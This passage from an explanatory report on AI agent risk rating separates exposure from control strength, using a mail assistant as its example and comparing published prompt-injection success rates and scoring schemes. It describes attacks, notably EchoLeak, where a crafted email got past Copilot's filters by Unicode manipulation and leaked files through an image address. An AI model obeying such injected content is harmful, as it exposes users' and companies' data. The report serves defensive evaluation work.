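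These calculations depend on the attempts being independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Presumably the model was easy to attack in some situations and resisted almost everything in others. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can therefore exaggerate the danger from a persistent attacker, so it is better to test with as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

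For the mail assistant, however, dependence also makes successful attacks harder to predict. A message that works once will probably work again, so the assistant could go two years without a successful attack and then suffer twenty in a week after someone finds wording that works and reuses it. The confidence intervals above assume independent trials, so they would be too narrow if the test messages were all variations on a few ideas.

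### Success rates in 2026 system cards

Some developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's cards for two models released in 2026. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and covered Claude Opus 4.8 after its card came out in May. In the listed graphical interface and browser tests, the models could reason at length before acting.

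| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 1 | On | 0.5% |

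With safeguards off and 200 attempts allowed, the success rate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on where the model was working. The coding result alone would give a company a seriously misleading picture of an assistant that clicks through websites. Safeguards cut the success rate by about 98% for Opus 4.8 in a browser with a single attempt, but by only about 27% for Opus 4.6 with 200 attempts. These reductions aren't comparable, because a single attempt is a much easier test than 200, and the safeguards may also have improved between February and May.

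In July, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios, a big improvement on earlier models. If each scenario counts as one trial, however, this result is compatible with a true rate of about 2.3% in similar scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1, released in September, did better on Gray Swan's test than any of Anthropic's earlier models.

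OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April, gives a single robustness score for known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the attack success rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. When most attacks fail, success rates are easier to read than robustness scores.

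OpenAI gave more detail for its next model, GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a success rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Attacks hidden in material that an agent processes succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against the Sol version of the model, a rate about 75 times higher. The mail assistant faces hidden attacks, so the 0.05% figure would be the wrong one for its rating.

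Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers are also hard to compare because the companies used different attackers. Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks, so a low success rate is stronger evidence of a good defence if the attacker could learn from its failures. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.5 score covers only known attacks.

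In all these cases, the developers chose what to publish about their own products. Public competitions offer a partial check. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large competition on attacks hidden in the emails, documents and code that agents read, which is close to the mail assistant's situation. Gray Swan led the project, and the co-authors include staff from the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are also co-authors, so the competition was not fully independent of the developers, but outsiders wrote the attacks.

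None of these rates can replace the 5% in the mail assistant example. The company's assistant has its own instructions, tools and filter, and the developers' test attacks may be stronger or weaker than the hostile mail it receives. The published rates can help the company choose a model, but the company will have to test its own assistant to rate it.

### Planning a safeguard evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published guidance on how to organise such tests. It deals with misuse safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

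1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, against whom and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Collect and document evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

Setting the requirement before testing makes it harder to declare whatever number comes out acceptable. "The assistant refuses harmful requests" is too vague to test. A better requirement would be that an employee with an ordinary account and no technical training can't use the assistant to write fraudulent letters to colleagues, even after a full day of trying. Testers would then know whom to imitate and how long to keep trying.

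UK AISI groups safeguards by what they do. System safeguards, such as refusals, prevent harmful behaviour by people who already have access. Access safeguards keep people who might cause harm from getting access, for example by giving accounts only to staff who need the assistant. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time, much like FAIR-CAM's variance management controls. A company that tested only the refusals would not notice that a former employee's account still works.

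UK AISI accepts evidence from attacks by human testers, automated attacks and tests on existing datasets, whether run on the whole system or on individual safeguards. It recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or review what the developer has gathered. The underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case that shows how a developer could use evaluation results to argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

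The guidance wasn't written for prompt injection or honest mistakes, but its steps work for both. Companies are probably most likely to skip the reassessment plan. New jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions, can weaken a safeguard that nobody has changed. The company's own changes to other parts of the system can also weaken it. If the company tests its mail filter in May and switches the assistant to a new model in June, it will have run its 300 clean trials on the old system.

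## Where exposure ends and control begins

If the filter fails after the switch to the new model, the assistant can still open every file it could before, so exposure hasn't changed even though control strength has dropped. The company can't see this from a single combined rating, so it can't tell how much harm is possible when a control stops working.

Adversa AI's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Security Risks* describes EchoLeak, an attack on the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. One crafted email could steal internal files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had filters against hidden instructions on by default, but the researchers bypassed them by manipulating Unicode characters. Copilot could read whatever its user could read, and the attack sent the stolen data out in the address of an image that Copilot loaded automatically. Microsoft patched the flaw in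 May 2025, but the patch didn't reduce the number of files an employee's Copilot can open.

Exposure and control strength also rest on different evidence. An administrator can establish exposure by listing permissions and trying them, and the result holds until someone changes the system. Testers have to measure control strength by attacking the system, and it can fall overnight when someone publishes a new technique. The company can reduce exposure by closing the payroll folder and strengthen control by buying a better filter, but a merged rating of "medium" doesn't show which it needs.

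### Can anyone rate risk without controls?

People who use FAIR have a serious objection to the inherent-risk half of this scheme. Rachel Slabotsky, in *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, describes clients who weren't comfortable rating their current risk until they had an inherent rating to start from. But their "inherent" rating excluded only some of their controls. Excluding all of them would have meant assuming no background checks on staff and no locks on any door, and almost any scenario looks high-risk then. Security Art Work's *De-constructing risk management (I)* (2021) points out that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, doesn't define inherent risk.

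Jack Jones, who created FAIR, suggested using "inherent" for the risk a company has today, with its existing controls, and "residual" for the risk that would remain after it added more. FAIR Institute's *take another look at inherent risk* describes a different workaround, in which every attack is assumed to succeed and cause as much damage as it can. If all 100 hostile messages a year succeeded against the mail assistant, the expected loss would be $4 million even at the average cost of $40,000 each. That is 20 times the $200,000 estimate. Either figure could appear in a report as the assistant's inherent risk.

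Jones later proposed something similar for ransomware, according to Slabotsky. The analyst sets the probability of an attack in the next year at 100% and adds up the worst-case losses. The analyst can defend the resulting number, but it leaves out the attack surface. An assistant that reads mail from anyone would get the same rating as one that reads mail only from colleagues if both could open the same files.

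The usual reply is that a rater only has to list the controls the rating leaves out. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* defines inherent risk as the level of risk before anyone acts to change its impact or likelihood. This works as a baseline if the rater lists those actions. Causal Capital's *inherent vs residual exposure* (2012) argues that analysts can model how the two are related without asking staff to imagine every control failing at once. Jones has also offered a definition of this kind, the risk that exists "when key controls fail".

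This reply works for the mail assistant, because a second rater could check the claim "$200,000 a year with the spam filter, staff passwords and the model's own training in place, but without the new mail filter". It works less well for comparing products. If one vendor includes its built-in filter in the baseline and another doesn't, their inherent ratings will differ even if the products are identical, so the buyer has to apply the same baseline to both.

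Another complaint from the FAIR Institute's working group is that an inherent rating often combines many scenarios and a control rating combines many controls, some of which are irrelevant to some of the scenarios. A mail filter, for instance, has no bearing on the wrong-contract scenario. Naming the baseline doesn't solve this problem, so the rater has to name the scenario as well.

Exposure is less vulnerable to Jones's objection than inherent risk is, because a rater can list the files an account can open without imagining a company without locks. But a rater who scores exposure "before any credit for controls" still has to decide what counts as a control, and published rubrics are inconsistent about this.

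### Measures that count twice

In CBRA, the Cloud Security Alliance tells raters to lower the autonomy score when a system has enforced guardrails, such as approvals for sensitive actions, narrow tool permissions, sandboxes and circuit breakers. Short-lived credentials lower the permissions score, and rate limits and easy rollback lower the impact score. Since CBRA multiplies its four factors, an approval step that lowers the autonomy score from 3 to 2 cuts the total by a third.

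The total determines the risk tier, and the tier determines which controls the organisation must have. This is circular because an agent with strict limits on its actions could score low enough to leave the high tier, where those limits are mandatory, and its owner could then drop them. The Alliance does ask for regular rescoring and for records that prove the controls are in use, which should catch some of these cases.

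AIRQ scores defences separately, but some settings change both the defence score and the blast radius. Blocking the network by default, with a list of permitted sites, lowers an agent's network factor from 3 or 4 to 1, which takes 1 to 1.5 points off its blast radius. The same block is one of the requirements for the top isolation score. Approval gates also affect both scores. If the company made the mail assistant wait for approval before sending, its blast radius would fall from 3.4 to 2.6 (counting mail as network access), and its defence score could rise by up to two points.

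Adversa AI says its method avoids double counting because attack surface measures how easily an attacker can reach a capability while blast radius measures the damage the capability allows, and because every control belongs to exactly one of the five defence types. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses overlap between exposure and defence. The attack-surface scale itself includes this overlap, since a factor scores 1 for "minimal exposure with strong controls in place".

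A rating can also count a failed control twice. In Adversa AI's profile of Copilot, the EchoLeak attack raises three attack-surface factors to the maximum of 5 and is also the reason Copilot scores 0 out of 3 for output guardrails. The requirement that a user confirm outgoing mail appears under both autonomous action and action controls. Copilot scores 2 out of 4 for autonomous action. It scores 1 out of 3 for action controls because researchers had triggered other tools without approval.

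### Counting each measure once

A rater can usually classify a measure by asking what would have to happen for the system to do what the measure is meant to prevent. If someone would have to give the system something new, such as a credential, a tool or a connection, the system lacks the ability and its exposure is lower. If a barrier would only have to break, or a reviewer miss something, the system already has the ability and the measure is a control.

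| Measure | Version that lowers exposure | Version that counts as a control |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | The assistant's account has no right to open the payroll folder | The assistant's instructions forbid it to open the folder, or a separate program checks each request |
| Sandbox | The machine has no network connection and holds no real files | A barrier separates the agent from a network and files that the machine can reach |
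| Refusal training | The model never learned the skill | The model has the skill but usually declines to use it |
| Human approval | The assistant can only write drafts, and staff send them from their own accounts | The assistant sends the message when a person clicks "approve" |

Permission limits are the hardest of these to classify, because a file server has to enforce them and its software can also fail. But the server's checks protect the folder from every account in the company, so it makes sense to treat the limits as part of the baseline. The company should then give the assistant no extra credit for "least privilege" when rating its controls.

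Sandboxes are nearly always controls, because a single configuration error can undo them, as it did in Anthropic's tests. A rater should therefore score an agent's exposure as if the sandbox were open, then credit the sandbox with whatever protection the evidence supports. Adversa AI warns that even a sandbox that works doesn't stop data from leaving through a channel the agent is allowed to use, so the rater should give it no credit against that kind of theft.

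Refusal training leaves the skill in the model, which is why a jailbreak could get GPT-4o to complete more harmful tasks. A model's trained resistance to prompt injection is a control for the same reason, but the estimate should count it only once. The 5% success rate of attacks on the mail assistant already reflects this resistance. The company can leave it in the baseline and start from $200,000, or start from $4 million and assume the model stops 95% of the attacks, which also gives $200,000. The second option probably overstates the model's resistance, since some of those attacks would have failed anyway. Starting from $200,000 and applying the 95% reduction again would give $10,000, which is too low by a factor of 20.

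Human approval is a control because its value depends on what the person notices. According to Adversa AI, a person overseeing an agent that operates a whole computer sees windows and labels, while the model works from screenshots and a coded description of the screen, so the person may approve something other than what the agent is about to do. Agents that run business processes often choose the evidence their approver sees. An approval step also can't stop actions that don't require approval. EchoLeak sent data out through an image address, so there was no outgoing email for the user to refuse. The draft-only assistant has the same limitation, since removing its right to send mail leaves any other channels open.

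The rule is therefore to write two lists, one for the baseline and one for controls, and to put every measure on exactly one of them. Baseline measures can affect only the exposure score, and controls can affect only the control score. Adding an approval step to the mail assistant leaves its blast radius at 3.4 and improves only its defences. Making it draft-only would lower the blast radius without improving its defences.

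Some cases will still require judgement, and two careful raters might put the file server's checks on different lists. This disagreement matters less if both raters publish their lists, because a reader can then move an item from one list to the other and see what changes.

### The survey of 100 agents

Adversa AI's June 2026 survey is the largest attempt so far to plot exposure against controls for real products. In the table, high exposure means an attack-surface score of at least 5 out of 10, and strong controls means a defence score of at least 7 out of 15.

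| | Weak controls | Strong controls |
|---|---|---|
| **High exposure** | 40% | 11% |
| **Low exposure** | 16% | 33% |

The most quoted result, that only 11% of agents are both capable and well defended, depends heavily on where Adversa AI set the exposure threshold. The survey found the lethal trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents, and any agent with the trifecta scores at least 4.8. Yet 49 agents score below 5. At most two of those lack the trifecta, so at least 47 score between 4.8 and 5.

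If the line were at 4.8, at least 98 agents would count as highly exposed, and at least 42 of them would have strong controls. The headline would then be that more than 40% of agents are both capable and well defended, even though no product had changed. Adversa AI acknowledges part of this problem, saying that several infrastructure tools score better overall than most of the 11 but miss the category because the trifecta minimum leaves them just under the line. It also calls for a written review of any agent within 0.3 points of a boundary. That would cover nearly half the survey, but the review can't change the score.

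Adversa AI says some classes, such as customer-service bots, score lower because they lack one part of the trifecta. But by its own count, every agent in the customer-service class has all three. Its press release also describes the 98% as agents that ship "critically vulnerable", although the trifecta alone guarantees only a medium score on AIRQ's scale.

The survey also reports that the most powerful agents have the least protection. Coding agents and agents that control a whole computer have the two highest average attack surfaces, the two largest blast radii and the two weakest sets of defences. Some of this pattern follows from the scoring, because a blocked network or an approval gate both lowers an agent's exposure and raises its defence score. Even if products had random combinations of features, the more exposed agents would tend to have lower defence scores.

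Some of the difference is probably real. Autonomous coding tools average 8.1 for attack surface, and coding assistants that work interactively with a person average 5.6. Both averages are far from the disputed line. About half of the 11 well-defended agents come from established business platforms that had access rules and audit systems long before anyone added AI to them. Rescoring the agents with network blocks and approval gates counted on only one side would show how much of the pattern is real.

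Another widely repeated finding is that tool execution explains 76% of the variance in blast radius across the survey. This strong correlation is unsurprising because the two scores are built from the same facts. AIRQ's tool-execution factor covers running code, file system access and credential exposure, which also make up half the weight of the blast radius score. Adversa AI's *Agent Rankings* also includes all six blast-radius factors in its description of the attack surface.

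Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* adds that the agents fall into two groups, those that execute tools and those that don't. Two well-separated groups can produce a figure like 76% even if tool execution explains little of the differences within each group. The finding may mean that vendors who let an agent run commands also tend to give it network access and the power to deploy software. Copilot is an exception. It scores only 1 out of 4 for tool execution, but its blast radius is 5.4, which AIRQ classes as high. An office assistant can do a lot of damage just by reading files and sending data out.

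The figure also changed as it spread. SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* says that tool execution accounts for 76% of blast radius, and Adversa AI's press release has much the same wording. The statistic is about differences between products, so it doesn't show that removing an agent's tools would remove 76% of the potential damage, though a reader could easily conclude that. SecurityWeek also calls the agents "tested", but Adversa AI says that AIRQ is not a penetration test. A series of AI programs collected public documents and scored the agents, and people reviewed the results that the programs flagged.

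The scores describe default settings, so the 40% in the worst category are agents that ship with weak protections. Some of their customers will have switched on better ones. Adversa AI also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a platform that monitors coding agents and blocks dangerous actions, and coding agents are among the survey's worst performers. That is a reason to check the scoring rules, which Adversa AI has published in enough detail for outsiders to do so.

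Some findings don't depend on the overlap between exposure and defence. Adversa AI compared vendors' compliance certificates with their agents' defences and found almost no correlation. Because certificates earn points under monitoring, it rightly left monitoring out of the comparison to avoid counting them twice. It also reports that confirmed real-world compromises cluster in connectors, marketplaces and software packages, while most attacks that use prompt injection to make an agent act are still laboratory demonstrations. That finding comes from incident records, so the scoring formula can't have produced it.

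The claim that sandboxing cuts residual risk by a factor of about 2.6 is the hardest to assess, because neither the survey nor the published method defines residual risk or gives a formula for it. Whatever the formula, the scoring favors sandboxed agents, because running code only in a sandboxed interpreter earns 1 out of 4 for code execution, compared with 3 for a full command line, and the sandbox also earns isolation points. The sandboxed agents are also different products from the unsandboxed ones, and some may be safer for other reasons. Measuring what a sandbox contributes would require attacking the same agent with and without the sandbox.

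## Combining the two scores

After scoring the mail assistant's exposure and controls separately, the company still has to decide whether to switch the assistant on. Most schemes give a single answer, but they reach it in different ways. A rater can choose the mandatory controls based on exposure alone, reduce the exposure score to account for the controls in place, put both scores into one formula, look up the pair in a table, or multiply probabilities. The same change, such as removing the assistant's permission to send mail, can move the result in opposite directions under different rules.

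### Exposure alone sets the controls

In CBRA, the Cloud Security Alliance uses the risk tier to decide how much of its catalogue of more than 240 controls a system needs. Low-risk systems need basic access limits and data protection, and medium-risk systems need most of the catalogue. High-risk systems need every relevant control, including adversarial testing, an independent audit at least once a year and a way for people to override the system.

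A mail filter that isn't part of the CBRA scores can't lower the tier, so the tier stays correct if the filter fails. The drawback is that the tier shows what the owner has to do but not whether the owner has done it, so an agent with every required control and an agent with none can both be rated "high".

A rater could give the mail assistant 2 for criticality, because it affects customers but staff could answer the mail themselves. It would probably get 3 each for autonomy, permissions and impact, since it sends mail without approval, passes material from company files to outsiders and could expose any file it can search. The four scores multiply to 54, the same as the corrected total for the Alliance's agent that changes access policies. The printed total of 48 can't be right, because no four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48.

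The Alliance doesn't say which totals belong in which tier, so each organisation has to set its own cut-offs, and the same total may be "high" at one company and "medium" at another. If an organisation starts its high tier at 50, the mail assistant is in that tier, but lowering any one of its three 3s to a 2 would reduce the total to 36 and remove it.

### A discount for mitigation

OWASP's AIVSS gives credit for controls by multiplying the whole score by a mitigation factor:

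AIVSS = (base + (10 − base) × factors/10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation

"Base" is the severity of the technical flaw, and "factors" is the total for the agent's ten features. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can copy, and because AI can now turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

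If a flaw has a base score of 5 and the agent's factors add up to 8, the agent's features add 5 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 3.88, for a total score of 8.9. The table compares this flaw with two of OWASP's examples. In one, an attacker uses an agent's code tools to infect internal systems. In the other, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers.

| | Base 5, factors 8 | Infected systems (base 9.4, factors 9) | Shifted goal (base 2.1, factors 6.5) |
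|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 8.9, High | 9.9, Critical | 7.1, High |
| Partial mitigation (0.83) | 7.4, High | 8.2, High | 5.9, Medium |
| Strong mitigation (0.67) | 5.9, Medium | 6.6, Medium | 4.7, Medium |
| Factors halved, no mitigation | 6.9, Medium | 9.7, Critical | 4.6, Medium |

Strong mitigation limits every score to 6.7, because the score before mitigation can't exceed 10. The High band starts at 7.0, so a flaw with strong mitigation is never rated worse than Medium, whatever an attacker could do if the mitigation failed. OWASP rates ten examples without mitigation, seven as Critical and three as High. With strong mitigation, all ten would be Medium, so an attacker taking over a host computer would get the same rating as an assistant giving poor answers.

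Halving the agent's factors barely lowers the score of the most severe flaw, because the features can add at most the difference between the base score and 10, which is 0.6 for a base of 9.4. OWASP advises restricting the agent when its features add more to the score than the flaw does. The shifted-goal example meets that condition, but by only a tenth of a point.

The last row probably understates the benefit of removing access, because the base score should usually fall too. AIVSS takes its base score from CVSS 4.0, which rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems. OWASP tells raters to judge harm to other systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and connections. If halving the agent's factors also reduced the base from 5 to 3, the score would be 5.7, slightly lower than with strong mitigation. A rater who updated only the factors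 would get 6.9 and might conclude that strong mitigation was the better choice.

The final score also doesn't show how much it depends on the control. A flaw with a base of 4.2 in an agent with factors of 3 and no mitigation scores 5.9, the same as the strongly mitigated flaw in the first column. If the mitigation failed, the first-column flaw would return to 8.9, while the other would stay at 5.9. Readers need the base, factors and mitigation to tell these cases apart, but OWASP makes it optional to record them alongside the score.

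The middle setting, partial mitigation, can lower a risk's score for a control that nobody has tested. Suppose prompt injection against the mail assistant has a base of 5. With the assistant's factors of 5.5, it scores 7.7, which is High. Counting an untested filter as partial mitigation would lower the score to 6.4, which is Medium.

### A score for "risk appetite"

AIRQ, the scheme from Adversa AI, combines attack surface (A), blast radius (B) and defence controls (D) in one formula:

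AIRQ = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher score is better. When D is 7, which Adversa AI treats as adequate, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals the blast radius. A larger attack surface lowers the score when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7.

| Agent | A | B | D | Score | AIRQ band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed agent with no defences | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3.1 | High risk |
| Same agent with a smaller blast radius | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | Critical risk |
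| Maximum exposure, no defences | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | High risk |
| Minimum exposure, full defences | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1.2 | Critical risk |
| Mail assistant | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1 | 2.0 | Critical risk |
| Mail assistant that only writes drafts | 4.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Critical risk |

Cutting an undefended agent's blast radius from 8 to 2 moves it into a worse band, even though a successful attack could now do much less damage. Making the mail assistant draft-only also lowers its score. (The table gives the assistant the minimum attack surface for the lethal trifecta. If the draft-only version's attack surface fell all the way to 1, it would still score only 0.9.)

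Adversa AI says the score measures how much "AI Risk Appetite" an agent supports, meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt when the defences match the exposure. The formula is designed to penalise reduced capability, even in a well-defended agent. The idea is sensible, because an agent that can barely do anything is of little use to a buyer, and a rating that rewarded only harmlessness would always favour the least useful product.

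The formula uses blast radius to represent usefulness, but an agent's blast radius can grow without the agent becoming more useful. Suppose the company gave the mail assistant passwords to its cloud systems, which the assistant doesn't need to answer mail. Its blast radius would rise from 3.4 to 4.9. If its attack surface stayed the same, its AIRQ score would improve from 2.0 to 2.8, although it would be no better at its job. Measuring the work an agent completes and reporting it separately would avoid this problem.

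The band names add to the problem because they present a score for supported capability as a statement about risk. Adversa AI describes a simple code-completion tool with no command line, web access or ability to write files as near the minimum risk on its scale. With attack surface and blast radius at their minimum of 1, such a tool could score no higher than 1.2, which is labelled "critical risk". An undefended agent with the maximum exposure scores 3.3, which is labelled only "high risk". These labels contradict Adversa AI's own quadrants, where agents with a small attack surface and weak defences have the "lowest risk posture". A buyer who wants to know how dangerous an agent is would do better to ignore the composite and read the three scores behind it.

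### The bank regulators' two-way table

US bank regulators took a different approach in their Cybersecurity Assessment Tool. They published it in 2015 through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates their supervision of banks. The tool rated whole banks, not AI systems, but the regulators faced the same problem of comparing exposure with protection.

In the version from FFIEC (2017), a bank rates its inherent risk on five levels, from "least" to "most". The questions include how many internet connections it has, which payment services it offers and what attacks it faces. A bank with 21 to 100 connections, for example, rates "moderate" on that question. The bank then rates the maturity of its practices from "baseline" to "innovative" in five areas, including security controls and incident response. To reach a level, it has to meet every applicable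 statement at that level and all lower ones, although an equivalent control also counts. ISACA's *The US FFIEC's Cybersecurity Assessment Tool in Numbers* counts 39 questions about inherent risk and 494 statements about controls in the tool.

The bank then finds its position in a table with inherent risk along one side and maturity along the other. There is no formula and no overall maturity score. FFIEC expects maturity to rise with inherent risk but doesn't set one correct level for each kind of bank. If maturity looks too low, the bank can reduce its inherent risk or improve its controls.

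In this format, the mail assistant might appear as "high exposure, weak controls", and the company could see two ways to improve its rating. Closing the payroll folder would reduce exposure, and testing and fixing the mail filter would strengthen controls. The chatbot with a mediocre filter and the command-line agent in a strong sandbox would also be far apart in the table, even though they had the same residual risk.

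However, a table can't show how much risk remains. If one system has high exposure and slightly weak controls and another has moderate exposure and very weak controls, the table doesn't show which to fix first. Its inputs can also hide important details. FFIEC suggests that a bank with mostly moderate answers can give itself a moderate profile, so one extreme answer may not affect the profile if the other 38 are ordinary. FFIEC does tell managers to consider whether a particular category adds risk. Maturity also describes a bank's practices more than how often its defences stop an attack.

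FFIEC retired the tool on 31 August 2025. FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement* calls the underlying controls sound and explains that the regulators chose not to update the tool to reflect newer government guidance, which banks can use directly. They retired it for that reason, not because the two-way table had failed, and the credit union regulator planned to keep supporting a similar tool.

### Multiplying probabilities

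Financial auditors use a rule with the same two halves, plus a third term for their own work:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an account contains a serious error, leaving aside the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls don't prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Multiplying the three gives the chance that the auditor approves accounts that are seriously wrong.

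Auditors can also work backwards from the risk they will accept to how much their own tests can miss. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% audit risk, assumes an error is certain without controls, and estimates that the controls miss half of such errors. The auditor's tests can then miss no more than 10% of the errors that get past the controls, because 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The company can use the same method to decide how strong the mail filter has to be. If it can accept an expected loss of $10,000 a year and the loss without the filter is $200,000, the filter may miss at most 5% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to see the filter stop 59 such attacks without a miss. Since only one hostile message in 20 succeeds without the filter, they would need about 1,200 messages to get 59 of these attacks. This is a lot of work, but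 the company knows what evidence it needs, which it couldn't learn from a rating of "strong".

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the events before it. Suppose the company has two controls, a filter on incoming mail and a check on outgoing replies, and each misses 10% of the attacks that would succeed without either control. If their failures are independent, 1% of these attacks get past both. If the outgoing check misses 60% of the attacks that get past the filter, 6% get past both, even though each control still misses only 10% overall.

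For the mail assistant, the two controls would reduce five otherwise successful attacks a year to 0.05 if their failures are independent, or 0.3 if they are dependent. The expected annual loss would be $2,000 or $12,000, respectively. Even $12,000 is far below the $200,000 expected without the controls, so two controls can be worth having even if their failures overlap. But if the failures are dependent, the company would underestimate its expected loss by a factor of six by multiplying the two advertised failure rates.

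Overlap like this is likely if both controls use the same language model, since wording that gets past one may get past the other. One administrator's mistake could also switch both off. To measure the overlap, testers should try the second control on attacks that got past the first. If the filter misses 10%, they need about 1,000 attacks that would succeed without the controls to get 100 useful trials of the outgoing check.

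### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Like the audit formula, CBRA multiplies its inputs, but those inputs are ranks. A permissions score of 3 means more access than a score of 1, though not necessarily three times the danger. Replacing the scores with other numbers in the same order can therefore reverse which of two deployments is rated riskier.

Suppose one system scores 3, 3, 1 and 1 on CBRA's four factors and another scores 2, 2, 2 and 1. The products of their scores are 9 and 8, so the first looks riskier. If the Alliance had numbered its low, medium and high levels 1, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the products would be 16 and 27, and the second would look much riskier. Both numberings keep the levels in the same order, so the ranking of the two systems depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

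One solution is to replace ranks with quantities. An assessor can multiply three successful attacks a year by $40,000 per attack because doubling either number doubles the expected loss. Another solution is to drop the arithmetic and write rules for particular combinations, such as the lethal trifecta minimum.

AIVSS scores are also ranks, but the formula subtracts the base score from 10 and multiplies the result, which treats the gaps between scores as real distances. OWASP tells users to rely on the severity bands instead of the decimals, and it is working on decision trees that recommend a response based on the facts about a flaw. Decision trees can use ranks safely because they don't add or multiply them.

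### Attackers who respond to the defence

Even real probabilities can mislead if the attacker reacts to the defender. Analysts protecting US infrastructure from terrorism have often calculated risk by multiplying the chance of an attack (threat), the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage it would do (consequence). Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that this formula ignores links between the three terms, and that a defender can't use it to work out how best to divide a budget.

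Such a link changes the expected loss for the mail assistant. Suppose 2% of hostile messages succeed in the first half of the year and 8% in the second, after a change of model, so the average of the two rates is still 5%. If attackers send 50 messages in each half, five succeed, and the expected loss is $200,000. If they notice the weakness and send 20 in the first half and 80 in the second, 6.8 succeed, and the expected loss is $272,000. Multiplying the annual averages gives $200,000 in both cases because it ignores that attackers sent more messages when the assistant was weaker.

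Cox also points out that risks calculated this way can't simply be added together. If two of the company's assistants can open the same payroll folder, adding their risks may count the loss of that folder twice.

Attackers may base their plans on the rating. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. That leaves the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker used it. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed, and then almost any ranking would turn out to be right.

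Keeping the rating secret doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success on target A and a 60% chance on target B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at both. Given these odds, the attacker should choose B, so an ordinary risk assessment would spend the whole budget there.

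Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead, and otherwise the attacker turns to A. Defending only B saves an expected 540,000 lives, and dividing the budget saves 576,000. If the attacker's research could change the odds only slightly, concentrating on B would still be the better plan. The right defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula doesn't include.

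Attackers can easily do this kind of research on many AI systems. Anyone who can write to the mail assistant can try different wordings and study the replies, and a determined attacker could buy the same filter and practise on it. Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that fits what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst of those cases. Cox suggests modelling the attacker's best response to each possible defence.

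In *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, Ezell defends the use of conventional probabilities in terrorism risk analysis, while accepting that they have limitations, and favours trying several methods side by side. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that experts can't produce valid probabilities for choices that depend on knowledge the experts lack.

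For the mail assistant, the answer probably depends on who is attacking. If thousands of strangers send the same hostile text to every company they can find, last year's success rate is a reasonable guide to next year's, but not to the chances of one thief who wants this company's payroll file and has weeks to prepare. The wrong-contract error involves no attacker, so the critique doesn't apply and the company can use ordinary error rates.

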